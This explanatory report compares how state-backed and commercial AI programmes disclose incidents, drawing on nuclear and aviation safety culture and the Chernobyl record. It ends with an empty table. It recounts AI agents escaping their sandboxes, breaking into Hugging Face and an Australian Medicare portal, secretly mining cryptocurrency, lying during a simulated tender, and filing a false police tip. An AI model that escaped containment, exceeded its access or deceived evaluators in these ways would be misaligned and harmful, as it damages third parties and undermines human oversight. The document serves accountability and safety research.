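# Safety culture, accident disclosure and incident reporting in state-backed AI programmes

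## What counts as an incident, and what makes an AI programme state-backed

If a state-backed laboratory's AI agent broke into another organisation's systems, it is unclear whether the public would find out. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Agents have already broken into systems that did not belong to their operators, and the best-known case came from OpenAI, the private American company that makes ChatGPT.

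ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents on ExploitGym, a collection of real software flaws that measures how well AI models can exploit them. Some of the agents escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. *Deviant Machines* (2026) gives the dates. The main intrusion ran from July 10 to July 12, and Hugging Face announced it on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. On July 20 OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack, and it said so publicly the next day. On August 26 OpenAI published a technical report, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent investigation. The victim, the developer and outside investigators had therefore all published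 accounts within seven weeks of the break-in.

The record so far does not show whether a laboratory with government backing would have done the same. Colville considers a similar question about Chinese laboratories in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* and expects that they would not. Reuters journalists reviewed more than 200 documents and interviewed a dozen experts and people familiar with the industry for *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*, published in The Straits Times. They found no evidence that a Chinese agent had escaped to the wider internet, but Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told them that incidents might not reach the public. The lack of known incidents could therefore mean either that none occurred or that they were kept quiet.

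China is only part of the subject, because the United States government also runs AI programmes and some Chinese developers are private firms. Comparing "state" programmes with "commercial" ones first requires a closer definition of what is being concealed and of the state's role in it.

### Safety culture and just culture

Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that decide whether people in an organisation notice, report and correct hazards. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in 1986, in their review of the Chernobyl accident, but left its meaning open. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually called INSAG-4 after the advisory group that wrote it, defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at a nuclear plant receive, "as an overriding priority",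 "the attention warranted by their significance".

The group saw that the attitudes in its definition were hard to observe, and that every operator was likely to insist it already had the right ones. INSAG-4 therefore turns to outward signs and closes with several pages of questions that an organisation can ask about itself. Many concern mistakes, such as whether there is a system for reporting individuals' errors, whether staff use it even when an error had no visible effect, and whether anyone consults the people involved in an event before the final account is released.

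Harmless errors can expose the same weaknesses in training or procedure as accidents do. Suppose a technician leaves a valve open and a colleague closes it in time to prevent a flood. Perhaps only those two people know about the error, and if they say nothing, the weakness stays. INSAG-4 therefore asks managers to treat errors less as a matter of concern than as experience to learn from, and to encourage staff to report faults in their own work. It reserves disciplinary measures for repeated deficiency and gross negligence. Even in those cases, it says managers must strike "a delicate balance", because punishing people too readily teaches them to hide errors.

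Ownership plays no part in this definition, but INSAG-4 (1991) does place duties on governments. They should give regulators enough staff, money and power to work without undue interference, and they should try to reduce commercial and political obstacles to the exchange of safety information between countries.

Aviation law balances learning and punishment through a principle called just culture. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) defines it as a culture in which front-line staff are not punished for actions and decisions in keeping with their training and experience, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. A pilot who reports misreading a confusing chart should therefore go unpunished, while one who knowingly skips a required check cannot claim the same protection. Under the regulation, the only purpose of reporting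 is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to assign blame. The United States does something similar by separating the agency that receives reports from the one that enforces the rules. Pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to fine them, and the aviation regulator grants limited immunity for events short of an accident.

A European Commission report on how the regulation has worked singles out the just-culture provisions as difficult to put into practice. Part of the difficulty is that reporting can serve two purposes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine safety-critical American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and pharmaceuticals. Some of their reporting systems are meant to help the industry learn, and others to help an authority hold companies responsible. Few try to do both,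 because the prospect of a fine discourages the voluntary reports that people learn from.

In AI, a laboratory can have an excellent internal safety culture and still publish nothing about its incidents. Just culture addresses the fears of individuals, such as an engineer who has to tell her manager that she set up a test environment wrongly. It does much less about the organisation's fears of telling outsiders. Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues, in a survey of proposals for AI incident reporting, quote the argument that a developer that shares an incident suffers the damage to its reputation, while the benefit spreads to everyone who learns from it.

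### Incidents, near misses, failed tests and vulnerabilities

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts significantly outside the limits its operator set. The break-in at Hugging Face was one. Another appears in *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper by a team that trained an agent on servers at Alibaba Cloud, the computing arm of the Chinese company Alibaba. Early one morning, the cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The team at first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder, but when it compared the times of the alerts with its training logs, it found that its own agent was the cause. The agent had opened a remote-access connection to an outside address and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency, though no instruction had called for either.

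This was public disclosure, meaning an account that anyone can read, but it was easy to miss because the team described what happened in a passage on how it put together its training data.

A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable risk of an incident but did not become one. According to Colville, papers from Chinese laboratories include examples in which agents used network access that their sandboxes had left open. If such an agent damages nothing and stays within its permissions, no incident has occurred, but a more capable agent with the same access might do worse. The same papers also describe agents crashing the laboratory's internal infrastructure, which harmed the developer, if no one else.

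A failed safety test is also different, because someone arranged it to see what the system would do. The Straits Times describes a test in which agents running on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot lied about their capabilities to win a simulated business tender, then kept lying when told to try again. No real customer lost money, but such a result is evidence about what a model may do later, so a developer that withholds it is withholding safety evidence.

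A test can become an incident during a single run. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its sandbox during a cybersecurity test by an American firm, Frontier Security. This is a failed test unless the model uses the loophole to reach systems outside the test. OpenAI's agents were also taking a cybersecurity test, which became an incident when they reached other people's machines.

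A security vulnerability is a weakness in a system that an attacker could use. It is a condition rather than an event, and it may exist in a program for years before it leads to an incident. Wei and Heim distinguish flaws from incidents in this way. In their account, a flaw can lead to a near miss or harm only when the system meets an outside environment that exposes it. The Chinese laboratory Z.ai, for instance, kept a public list of vulnerabilities that its model GLM-5.3 had identified in software. It later took the list down and said that further findings would go through state vulnerability databases. Colville takes this as a sign that the government controls what laboratories may disclose. That is plausible, but the change of channel alone does not show who asked for it.

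Vulnerabilities need to be treated separately from incidents because there can be good reason to keep them secret. Publishing a flaw before it is fixed reveals it to attackers. That reason for secrecy is much weaker once an incident is over and the flaw has been fixed.

Not everyone uses the words this way. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, and they note that there was no generally agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. European aviation law uses "occurrence" for both accidents and events that could have led to one, and AI statutes set their own thresholds. The narrower usage is more useful for studying concealment because an incident often leaves a victim who may speak up, as Hugging Face did, while a near miss may have no witness outside the laboratory.

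### Four audiences for an account

Concealment means knowingly withholding an incident from those who are owed an account of it, so establishing concealment requires knowing who was owed one. The candidates are the organisation's own management, an authority, another government and the public. INSAG-4, a report by IAEA advisers, touches on all four in its self-examination questions. It asks whether junior staff can take safety concerns directly to the plant manager, whether required reports reach the regulator on time, how freely a country exchanges safety information with others, and whether the regulator routinely publishes reports on important problems.

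ChinaTalk notes that none of the agents in the July incident alerted a human to what they were doing. OpenAI did not recognise its own agents in the attack until July 20. Its silence between July 16 and July 20 was therefore a failure of monitoring rather than concealment, which would have required somebody at the company to know its agents were involved.

An account given to an authority is a report, and the authority may keep it confidential. Chinese rules of 2025 require operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and Colville points out that American federal law has no comprehensive duty of public disclosure either. A Chinese laboratory could therefore comply fully with the law without the public learning of a serious incident. Many advocates of incident reporting accept such confidentiality. One proposal in the collection by Stein-Perlman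 and colleagues would keep many reports within a regulatory body, which could still track where the dangers lie. Of the 51 people who answered a 2023 survey question cited in the same collection, 76 per cent strongly agreed and 20 per cent somewhat agreed that leading AI laboratories should report accidents and near misses to state bodies and to each other. The question did not cover disclosure to the public.

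Another government may have a claim because an agent has entered its systems or harmed its citizens. OpenAI's agents accessed Australian government websites without authorisation, and at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney the company's chief strategy officer apologised for its handling of the matter. Homeland Security Newswire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, a version of Colville's argument, reports that he acknowledged OpenAI should have told the Australian government sooner. Governments also publicise the failures of foreign developers. *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, relays a warning from China's Ministry of State Security about OpenAI agents that took over a German programmers' website and posted more than 10,000 messages there. The ministry's willingness to discuss an American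 company's incident does not show how it would handle a Chinese one.

The public is usually the last to learn of an incident, but Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly four days before OpenAI understood its own role in it. A developer can also minimise an incident by admitting it but understating its scale, cause or seriousness. Outsiders may find this harder to detect than silence, because the account looks complete.

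### Four questions about state backing

"State-backed" is also hard to define, because it combines four questions that often have different answers: who sets a programme's goals, who pays for it, who regulates it, and who may inspect it.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, shows how a company's funding can change without its control changing. Liang Wenfeng founded it with profits from his hedge fund. He led its June 2026 funding round himself and kept control of the company, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. The next round, of roughly 100 billion yuan, brought in a much broader group of investors. They included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The Standard's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng cements place as world's richest AI model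 creator* names the state telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom and the chipmaker SMIC.

BGR's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* reports that state bodies supplied 27 per cent of that round. With the company valued at about 608 billion yuan, that would give them between 4 and 5 per cent of DeepSeek. Liang still holds 67.4 per cent, down from 81.65 per cent in June, according to registry filings cited in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). On paper, then, DeepSeek is mostly owned by its founder, with a small state holding. But a government that licenses a product, or decides who may buy scarce chips, can put pressure on a company even if it owns no shares in it.

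The main question about regulation is how separate the regulator is from the operator. INSAG-4 asks governments to minimise conflicts of interest in safety matters. It also says that relations between a regulator and an operator should be open and cooperative, but formal enough for two bodies with different responsibilities. A ministry that both runs and regulates a programme lacks this separation. A state-funded institute under a state regulator falls somewhere between that case and full separation, since two agencies of one government may or may not be willing to embarrass each other.

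The IAEA advisers asked what access regulators had to documentation, facilities and operating staff. The AI equivalent is regulatory access, an outside body's power to obtain records, test systems or question staff. Open weights, which are published model parameters, let anyone run and test the finished model. But outsiders can't learn from them what happened on the developer's servers during training, where the Alibaba Cloud incident came to light and OpenAI's message-posting agents operated.

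The table shows where six programmes stand on these questions. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain, an AI company, in 2025. The US Defense Department began Project Maven in 2017, at first to identify objects in drone footage.

| Programme | Who sets the goals | Who pays | Who regulates | Who may look inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its founder, as majority owner | Private investors, with a minority of state money | Chinese authorities | Chinese authorities; anyone can test its open weights |
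| Alibaba | Company management | Shareholders and customers | Chinese authorities; stock-market regulators for its finances | Chinese authorities; anyone can test the models it releases openly |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Its leadership, in line with government plans | Mainly government | Chinese authorities, part of the same state | Its government backers; anyone can test its open weights |
| Humain | A board under the Saudi crown prince (2025) | The sovereign wealth fund | Saudi authorities, part of the same state | Its owner and Saudi authorities |
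| OpenAI | Company management and board | Investors and customers; a defence contract worth up to $200 million (2025) | US federal and state authorities; foreign regulators where it sells | Evaluators by agreement; courts and legislatures that demand records |
| Project Maven | The US Defense Department | Congress, through the defence budget | Mainly the department itself | Congressional committees, government auditors and the department's inspector general |

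Only Project Maven is clearly a state-directed programme, meaning that a government sets its goals and operations. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Humain are better described as state-backed developers, which run themselves but depend on a government for money, computing power, contracts or protection. DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI are commercially regulated programmes because each is a company that answers to a separate authority, though all three have ties to a state. Those ties can change quickly, as DeepSeek's did within a few months.

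A comparison of DeepSeek with OpenAI, the kind commentators make most often, is therefore largely a comparison of two private companies under two governments. If DeepSeek disclosed less, the cause might be Chinese law or politics, the company's habits, or its more limited experience with dangerous systems, but state ownership would be an unlikely explanation. A fairer test of the effect of ownership would compare Shanghai AI Laboratory with Alibaba, or Project Maven with OpenAI, because both members of each pair are in the same country.

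### Three views of why programmes conceal

There are three competing explanations for why a programme hides its accidents. The first is that state direction leads to concealment, because a government that runs a programme has its own reputation at stake and power over the people who might speak, so it hides accidents that a separate regulator would disclose. The second is that commercial developers hide accidents whether or not a state is involved, because disclosure invites lawsuits, alarms investors and customers, and helps rivals. The third is that secrecy matters more than ownership, so programmes closed to outsiders tend to hide their accidents and open ones tend to reveal them, whether a ministry or a company is in charge.

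## The view that state direction leads to concealment

People who expect governments to hide AI accidents often have Chernobyl in mind. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley's 2023 Foreign Affairs article, *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, opens with the 1986 disaster and argues that the danger of AI accidents is now most severe in China. Both worked at the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, when they wrote it. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, questions only whether Chinese laboratories would disclose a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

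All three write about an authoritarian state, and none claims that a publicly owned laboratory in a democracy would behave the same way. The view that state direction itself leads to concealment is therefore broader than their claims.

### The premises

Their case comes down to three premises and a conclusion, though they do not set it out in this form:

1. A government that presents a technology as a national achievement suffers embarrassment when the technology fails.
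2. The officials who judge a failure are often partly responsible for it.
3. Journalists, courts and victims cannot force those officials to give an account.
4. Bad news therefore stops, both on its way up to the leadership and on its way out to the public.

China's government has said that it wants AI to raise the country's standing. In an earlier essay for the China Media Project, Colville notes that the State Council's 2017 AI plan put international status ahead of security and economic growth among AI's expected benefits. Drexel and Kelley point to the official goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. An accident at a prominent Chinese laboratory would therefore damage a national project as well as a company, and senior government officials would have reason to play it down.

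Drexel and Kelley draw their evidence for the premise about officials mainly from public health. By their count, at least a million people in China contracted HIV in the 1990s by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions. Local officials had early reports but suppressed the evidence for years to protect their careers. Many were promoted even after the suppression became known.

Drexel and Kelley recall that Chinese authorities harassed and detained doctors and journalists who tried to share information about COVID-19. In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley told Joe Webster that whistleblowers in China have essentially no protection and do little to raise public awareness.

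Colville applies the same reasoning to AI. If one Chinese company's agents broke into another Chinese company's servers, the victim, unlike Hugging Face, might tell only the authorities, and so could the developer. The same officials would then decide whether anyone else found out.

The evidence that officials do not pass on bad news comes from two epidemics. According to Drexel and Kelley, the Chinese government covered up the 2002 SARS outbreak for about four months, and the virus went on to infect more than 8,000 people worldwide and kill 774. The government then spent $850 million on public health systems meant to prevent another cover-up. Yet China did not acknowledge that COVID-19 could spread from person to person until January 20, 2020, weeks after the first recorded case in Wuhan in December 2019. By then, seven million people had left the city. The spending seems to have improved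 the reporting systems without changing what officials risked by using them.

Drexel and Kelley call the long-term result "disaster amnesia". If people rarely hear about accidents, they cannot press for safer practice, and businesses that cut corners face few consequences. They connect this with a survey in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. The survey is weak evidence of amnesia because, as they acknowledge, China's escape from poverty coincided with rapid technological progress, which gives people another reason for optimism.

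The historical cases have a different weakness. Drexel and Kelley chose disasters that authoritarian governments handled badly, and did not count how often companies or elected governments hid comparable ones. Their list shows that such governments conceal accidents, but not that they do so more often than others. Chernobyl is the most useful case because investigators later worked out who had known what, and when.

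### What the Chernobyl operators did not know

The Chernobyl reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which graphite kept the chain reaction going and boiling water carried the heat away. The water also absorbed some of the neutrons that drove the reaction, so when more of it turned to steam, the reaction could speed up and make more heat and more steam.

The IAEA advisers' report *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, describes a further flaw, this one in the rods that operators lowered to shut the reactor down. Each absorbing rod had a length of graphite attached below it. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. Lowering the rod replaced that water with graphite. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before the absorbing part of the rod arrived,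 and under some conditions an emergency shutdown at first increased the reactor's power.

Soviet engineers had seen signs of trouble long before 1986. On November 30, 1975, an accident at the Leningrad plant, the first in the RBMK series, released radioactive material. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel, one of the tubes that held the uranium. The following year, the ministry responsible for the design set up a commission on the reactor's safety. The Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, asked for an additional, faster shutdown system, and the commission called for calculations to test whether the existing one was adequate. These requests suggest that the defective tube was not the whole problem.

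A later Soviet inquiry led by N. A. Shteynberg, whose report the IAEA reprinted in INSAG-7, concluded that the commission's members had understood that the design was at fault, and that nobody had told the people in charge of running RBMK plants the real cause.

Start-up tests in late 1983 revealed the fault in the rods at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Unit 4 of Chernobyl, the reactor that later exploded. This time the chief designer informed every RBMK plant, promised design changes and recommended a limit on the number of rods that operators could raise all the way. The Kurchatov Institute warned that the effect was extremely dangerous. But the designer made no changes, and the limit was never added to the operating instructions. The IAEA's advisers wrote that "apparently the matter was forgotten". Many of those involved seem to have believed that the dangerous conditions would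 never arise.

The Leningrad accident fits Drexel and Kelley's argument well. The accident was admitted but its cause was misstated, which is minimisation, and the people who most needed to know the real cause were not told. The response to the 1983 tests fits less well, because the plants did receive a notice. Shteynberg's commission thought the designers had not worked out how bad the consequences could be. Ignorance and inertia probably explain more of that failure than fear does.

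But the ignorance had its own cause. Soviet regulations required the designers to list every departure from the nuclear safety rules and get the safety authority's permission for each. They listed none for the newer Chernobyl reactors, and the authority approved the plant's safety report in 1975. Shteynberg's commission later found that the design broke nine articles of the rules. Until 1984 the authority was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design, so an inspector who challenged the design would have been challenging his own superiors. This arrangement is the best support in the case for the premise that officials judge failures for which they share responsibility.

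Foreign experts could not have warned anyone either. Laka (2011), in an anti-nuclear chronology of the Chernobyl disaster, notes that very little was known about the RBMK reactor before the accident. The IAEA's advisers believed that a competent independent review would surely have exposed the reactor's flaws.

On the night of April 25–26, 1986, the crew of Unit 4 ran a test of the plant's backup power. The reactor's output fell much too low, and the crew raised nearly all the rods to keep it running. They knew that the equivalent of at least 15 rods should stay in the core, but they thought this rule was meant to keep power evenly spread. They did not know that breaking it could make the steam effect much stronger and make the shutdown rods dangerous. The computer that calculated the equivalent number of rods in the core was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes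 to produce a reading.

The control rods entered the reactor just before the surge that destroyed it. The IAEA's advisers thought that inserting them "may well have been the decisive contributory factor", though they accepted that nobody might ever know for certain.

An honest account of the 1975 accident, or a serious response to the 1983 tests, would have given the crew a reason to stop. Shteynberg's commission judged that the remedies engineers proposed after those tests might have prevented the disaster. The World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* also lists the operators' lack of warning among the causes. INSAG-7 still faults the crew for changing the test plan on the spot when they knew the reactor was far from the state the plan required. But they did so without information that other parts of the Soviet nuclear industry already had.

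### From the first silence to INSAG-7

The Chernobyl reactor exploded at about 1:23 a.m. on April 26. The authorities evacuated the neighbouring town of Pripyat the next afternoon, but they made no public announcement and did not alert foreign governments. On the morning of April 28, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a nuclear plant in Sweden more than 1,000 kilometres away. Swedish scientists worked out that the wind had carried the material from the Soviet Union, and Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation. That evening, almost three days after the explosion, a Soviet newsreader announced in a few sentences that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl and that the government had set up a commission, but gave no radiation figures. The timing suggests that the Swedish inquiries forced the announcement.

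The delay itself did harm, because a prompt public warning against fresh milk would have spared many children part of their radiation dose. Radioactive iodine had settled on pasture and passed into milk, and thyroid cancer later rose sharply among people who had drunk that milk as children in Ukraine, Belarus and Russia.

After that the Soviet government became somewhat more open. On May 9 it told the head of the IAEA that it was willing to share information, and at the end of August its scientists presented a detailed account to foreign experts in Vienna. According to *Nuclear Engineering International*, a trade magazine, the academician Valery Legasov laid out the official position. The Soviet delegation blamed an extremely improbable series of rule violations by the crew and left out the fault in the rods. The IAEA advisers' *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl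 Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, relied on the Soviet account.

Officials in Moscow already had better information. According to Shteynberg's commission, reports to the government's inquiry had identified some of the design defects by early June. Less than a month and a half after the accident, the authorities announced changes to the reactors, including a new stopping point that kept the rods from rising all the way out of the core. People who could act on the defects therefore knew about them and did act, while Soviet scientists gave foreigners a different explanation.

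Some foreign scientists tried to reproduce the power surge from the Soviet data and had difficulty doing so with the steam effect alone. They looked for another mechanism and independently proposed the rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rods' effect at a conference in Vienna in 1987. By 1992 the IAEA's advisers also had two new Soviet studies, including Shteynberg's, and revised their explanation.

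| Question | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the accident? | Mainly the crew's violations of the rules | The reactor's design, the crew's actions and weak regulation together |
| Was it forbidden to run the reactor below 700 megawatts? | Yes, according to Soviet experts | No such rule existed, though there should have been one |
| Did the crew break the rules by switching off the emergency cooling? | Yes | No, the chief engineer had approved it |
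| Did the crew leave too few rods in the core? | Yes | Yes, but they did not know how dangerous this was |
| What was wrong with the shutdown system? | It was too slow | It was too slow and could at first speed up the reaction |

The advisers wrote that INSAG-1 would certainly have been different if the Soviet delegation had revealed the features of the rods. One critic of INSAG-7, also writing in Nuclear Engineering International, complained that a mistaken assumption about the cooling water was still circulating years after he had pointed it out to the IAEA's head.

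Much of the correction came from inside the Soviet state. The country's safety regulator set up Shteynberg's commission in February 1990, and by then the ministry that had designed the reactors was no longer in charge of nuclear supervision. The government still owned the reactors, but a separate body could now judge them, and censorship was loosening. Chernobyl is therefore better evidence for the premise about officials judging their own failures than for any claim about ownership.

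An earlier Soviet accident stayed secret for much longer. In the Kyshtym accident, named after a nearby town, a tank of radioactive waste exploded on September 29, 1957, at Mayak, a plant in the Urals that made plutonium for nuclear weapons. The authorities moved about 10,000 people out of the area over the next two years without a public explanation. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, wrote about the explosion in a British magazine in 1976, but the Soviet government admitted it only in 1989. The same state ran Chernobyl and disclosed the accident there in less than three days. Mayak, however, was a military site, and no foreign plant raised an alarm over its fallout as Forsmark did in 1986.

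### How much of this applies to Chinese AI

The Soviet government designed its reactors, ran them and supervised their safety. But China's best-known AI laboratories are mostly private firms, so officials can blame the company if one of its models causes an accident. They have shown that they are willing to. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe a campaign against technology companies between 2020 and 2022 in which the authorities suspended Ant Group's stock-market listing, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing firm Didi just after it listed in the United States. Companies can also push back. In 2023 regulators softened a strict draft regulation on generative AI after Chinese scholars criticised it and firms such as Baidu lobbied against it.

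This is a serious objection to the premise that those who judge a failure share responsibility for it, but it weakens the premise about embarrassment less. After DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, China's leaders invited AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings, and a disaster at a company they had celebrated would reflect badly on them even if they owned none of it. The campaign against technology companies also gives a firm reason to fear what the government might do after an accident, so it may hide one from the government too.

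Other programmes also meet some of the premises but not others. The officials behind Project Maven may well have to judge their own failures, but Congress and the American press can demand an explanation. DeepSeek answers to a separate authority but works in a country where the press has much less freedom than in the United States. All three premises would apply to an AI programme run by the Chinese military. Drexel and Kelley's argument should hold best for such a programme, but evidence to test it would also be hardest to get.

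Journalists in China can sometimes report a company's accident. In late 2025 a test car from Hello, a bike-sharing company that had moved into self-driving vehicles, ran over two pedestrians in Hunan province. Colville cites the crash in a China Media Project essay as evidence that companies put speed before safety, and his sources were two Chinese outlets, Caixin and Jiemian News. An industry insider told Jiemian that the company could not have gathered the road data it needed in the six months since its founding. The premise that the press cannot force an account of an accident is therefore too sweeping for private companies. However, an AI agent's escape on a laboratory's servers might have no witnesses, unlike a crash on a city street.

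Beijing also has reasons to want to know when AI goes wrong. Chinese policymakers treat AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that in May 2026 three government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a security risk and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from agents' misbehaviour. On September 1 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, called for particular vigilance about models that bypass their sandboxes and attack outside systems. A Korea Times columnist attributes Xi Jinping's insistence on human control of AI to his self-interest in maintaining order.

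The government could also act quickly on what it learned. Singer and Sheehan recount how it devastated the for-profit tutoring industry during its campaign of 2020 to 2022, so one can easily imagine it ordering an end to a training run.

All this weakens the claim that officials hide bad news from their leaders, because leaders who fear losing control will ask for it. But China's leaders presumably wanted early warning of epidemics after SARS, and local officials still had reasons to keep quiet. The same points hardly affect the claim that governments hide bad news from outsiders. Beijing could halt a dangerous project without telling anyone why, much as Moscow altered its reactors in 1986, after Chernobyl, while telling other countries that the crew was to blame.

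A state programme has no share price to protect and no customers who might leave, so an admission could do it less harm than it would do a company. This is a reason to doubt that states always have more to hide than companies do, but it does not make states candid. The Soviet nuclear industry had no shareholders, but more than a dozen other RBMK reactors were supplying electricity, and admitting the fault in Vienna would have raised doubts about all of them. Companies had something at stake too. According to Nuclear Engineering International, spokesmen for the Western nuclear industry trying to reassure a worried public stressed how different their reactors were but also endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error.

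Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, offers another explanation for the lack of known Chinese incidents: there may not yet be much to hide. Huawei is the main Chinese supplier of the computing equipment that advanced AI needs. In September 2026 Xu told reporters that Chinese developers perhaps could not perceive the risks that American ones did, and that they "may need to speed up their pace" until they could, according to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier risks*. *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) reports that an Oxford researcher agreed with Xu's premise.

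If Xu is right, China's silence is not evidence for Drexel and Kelley's premises, even if all of them are true. But Xu has an interest in the matter, since Huawei would gain from faster development. Chinese laboratories' own papers also already describe agents reaching outside their test environments. Drexel and Kelley answered a similar objection in 2023, arguing that being behind is little protection because developers can copy other people's advanced models, alter them and remove their safety features. Xu's explanation will also become less convincing as Chinese models improve.

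Kelley said in 2023 that relatively few people in China were speaking out about the dangers of AI, and that their influence was unclear. On September 30, 2026, Zeng Yi spoke out about them in Study Times, a newspaper the Communist Party's Central Party School publishes for officials. Zeng directs an AI safety institute under Beijing's municipal government. In Colville's translation, he warned that if the world continued to "cover up problems with information silos", AI's "Chernobyl moment" would be only a matter of time. He also argued that nobody should deploy AI more intelligent than humans until scientists had confirmed it was safe and controllable.

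His article counts against the idea that warnings cannot circulate inside a one-party state. Officials who read it learned from a scientist who works under the government that secrecy about AI is dangerous. But the examples Colville reports from it are about OpenAI and Anthropic having trouble controlling their agents. A Party newspaper can print those without embarrassing any Chinese laboratory or the officials who supervise it. An article in Study Times about an incident at a Chinese laboratory would be much stronger evidence against Drexel and Kelley.

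## The view that commercial developers conceal for their own reasons

Zeng was probably able to write about American failures because OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published accounts of them. But neither company told everyone about the failures promptly. A private developer can have strong reasons to keep an accident quiet even when no government's prestige is at stake.

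### What a company stands to lose

An honest account of an accident can become evidence in a lawsuit. If a developer's agent breaks into another company's servers, that company may sue, and a list of the warnings the developer missed would help prove negligence. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote that outside lawyers were key partners in its response, and that the experts hired to assist the lawyers included CrowdStrike, a security firm. American companies often hire investigators through their lawyers, partly because this can keep the findings out of court. The arrangement suggests that OpenAI was thinking about lawsuits, though it does not show that the company hid anything.

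Developers may also worry about losing customers. Businesses give AI developers their code and documents, and some let agents work inside their systems, so they may leave a developer that cannot control its own agents. OpenAI said in the introduction to its report that the attack had not affected customers' data or the company's products. That may well be true, but a company also has a strong commercial reason to say so early.

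A company going public will get less for its shares if bad news breaks shortly before the sale, but American securities law makes it liable if its offering documents leave out something important to investors. An offering therefore gives it more reason to delay news of small incidents, which its lawyers can call immaterial, than to hide a large one. The reports that companies published in 2026 do not show investors influencing any decision, though a company is unlikely to admit such influence in a technical report.

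Publicity can also bring new laws. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an intrusion by one of OpenAI's agents has strengthened the Australian government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

A company driven by these motives would hold back news of incidents it had found, tell victims late and vaguely, and publish only when someone else was about to. The dates of the 2026 incidents show how much of this happened.

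### Five cases from 2026

OpenAI dates the break-in at Hugging Face to July 11–13, a day later than *Deviant Machines* does. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to a system of autonomous AI agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to examine its agents, and on July 20 the two companies found that they were tracing the same stolen credentials. When OpenAI (2026) announced the connection, it wrote in the headline that the companies would "partner to address security incident during model evaluation", without indicating who had attacked whom.

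The Australian case began earlier, on June 18, when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age reconstructed the events from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament, which show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10. The Australian government had made the breach public by September 24, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported it.

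Anthropic's best-documented case did far less damage. The company had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anderson (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the model filled in a form on a police website on July 18, claiming it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Philadelphia's police department said that Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the department on October 7, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). Anthropic published its own account on October 9.

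Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's live website, as Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* recounts. The department never processed the applications.

Google took the longest to acknowledge an incident publicly. Tests of its Gemini models led to breaches in May, and the company confirmed them in September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them.

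| Case | When it happened | When the developer detected it | When the developer told those affected | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
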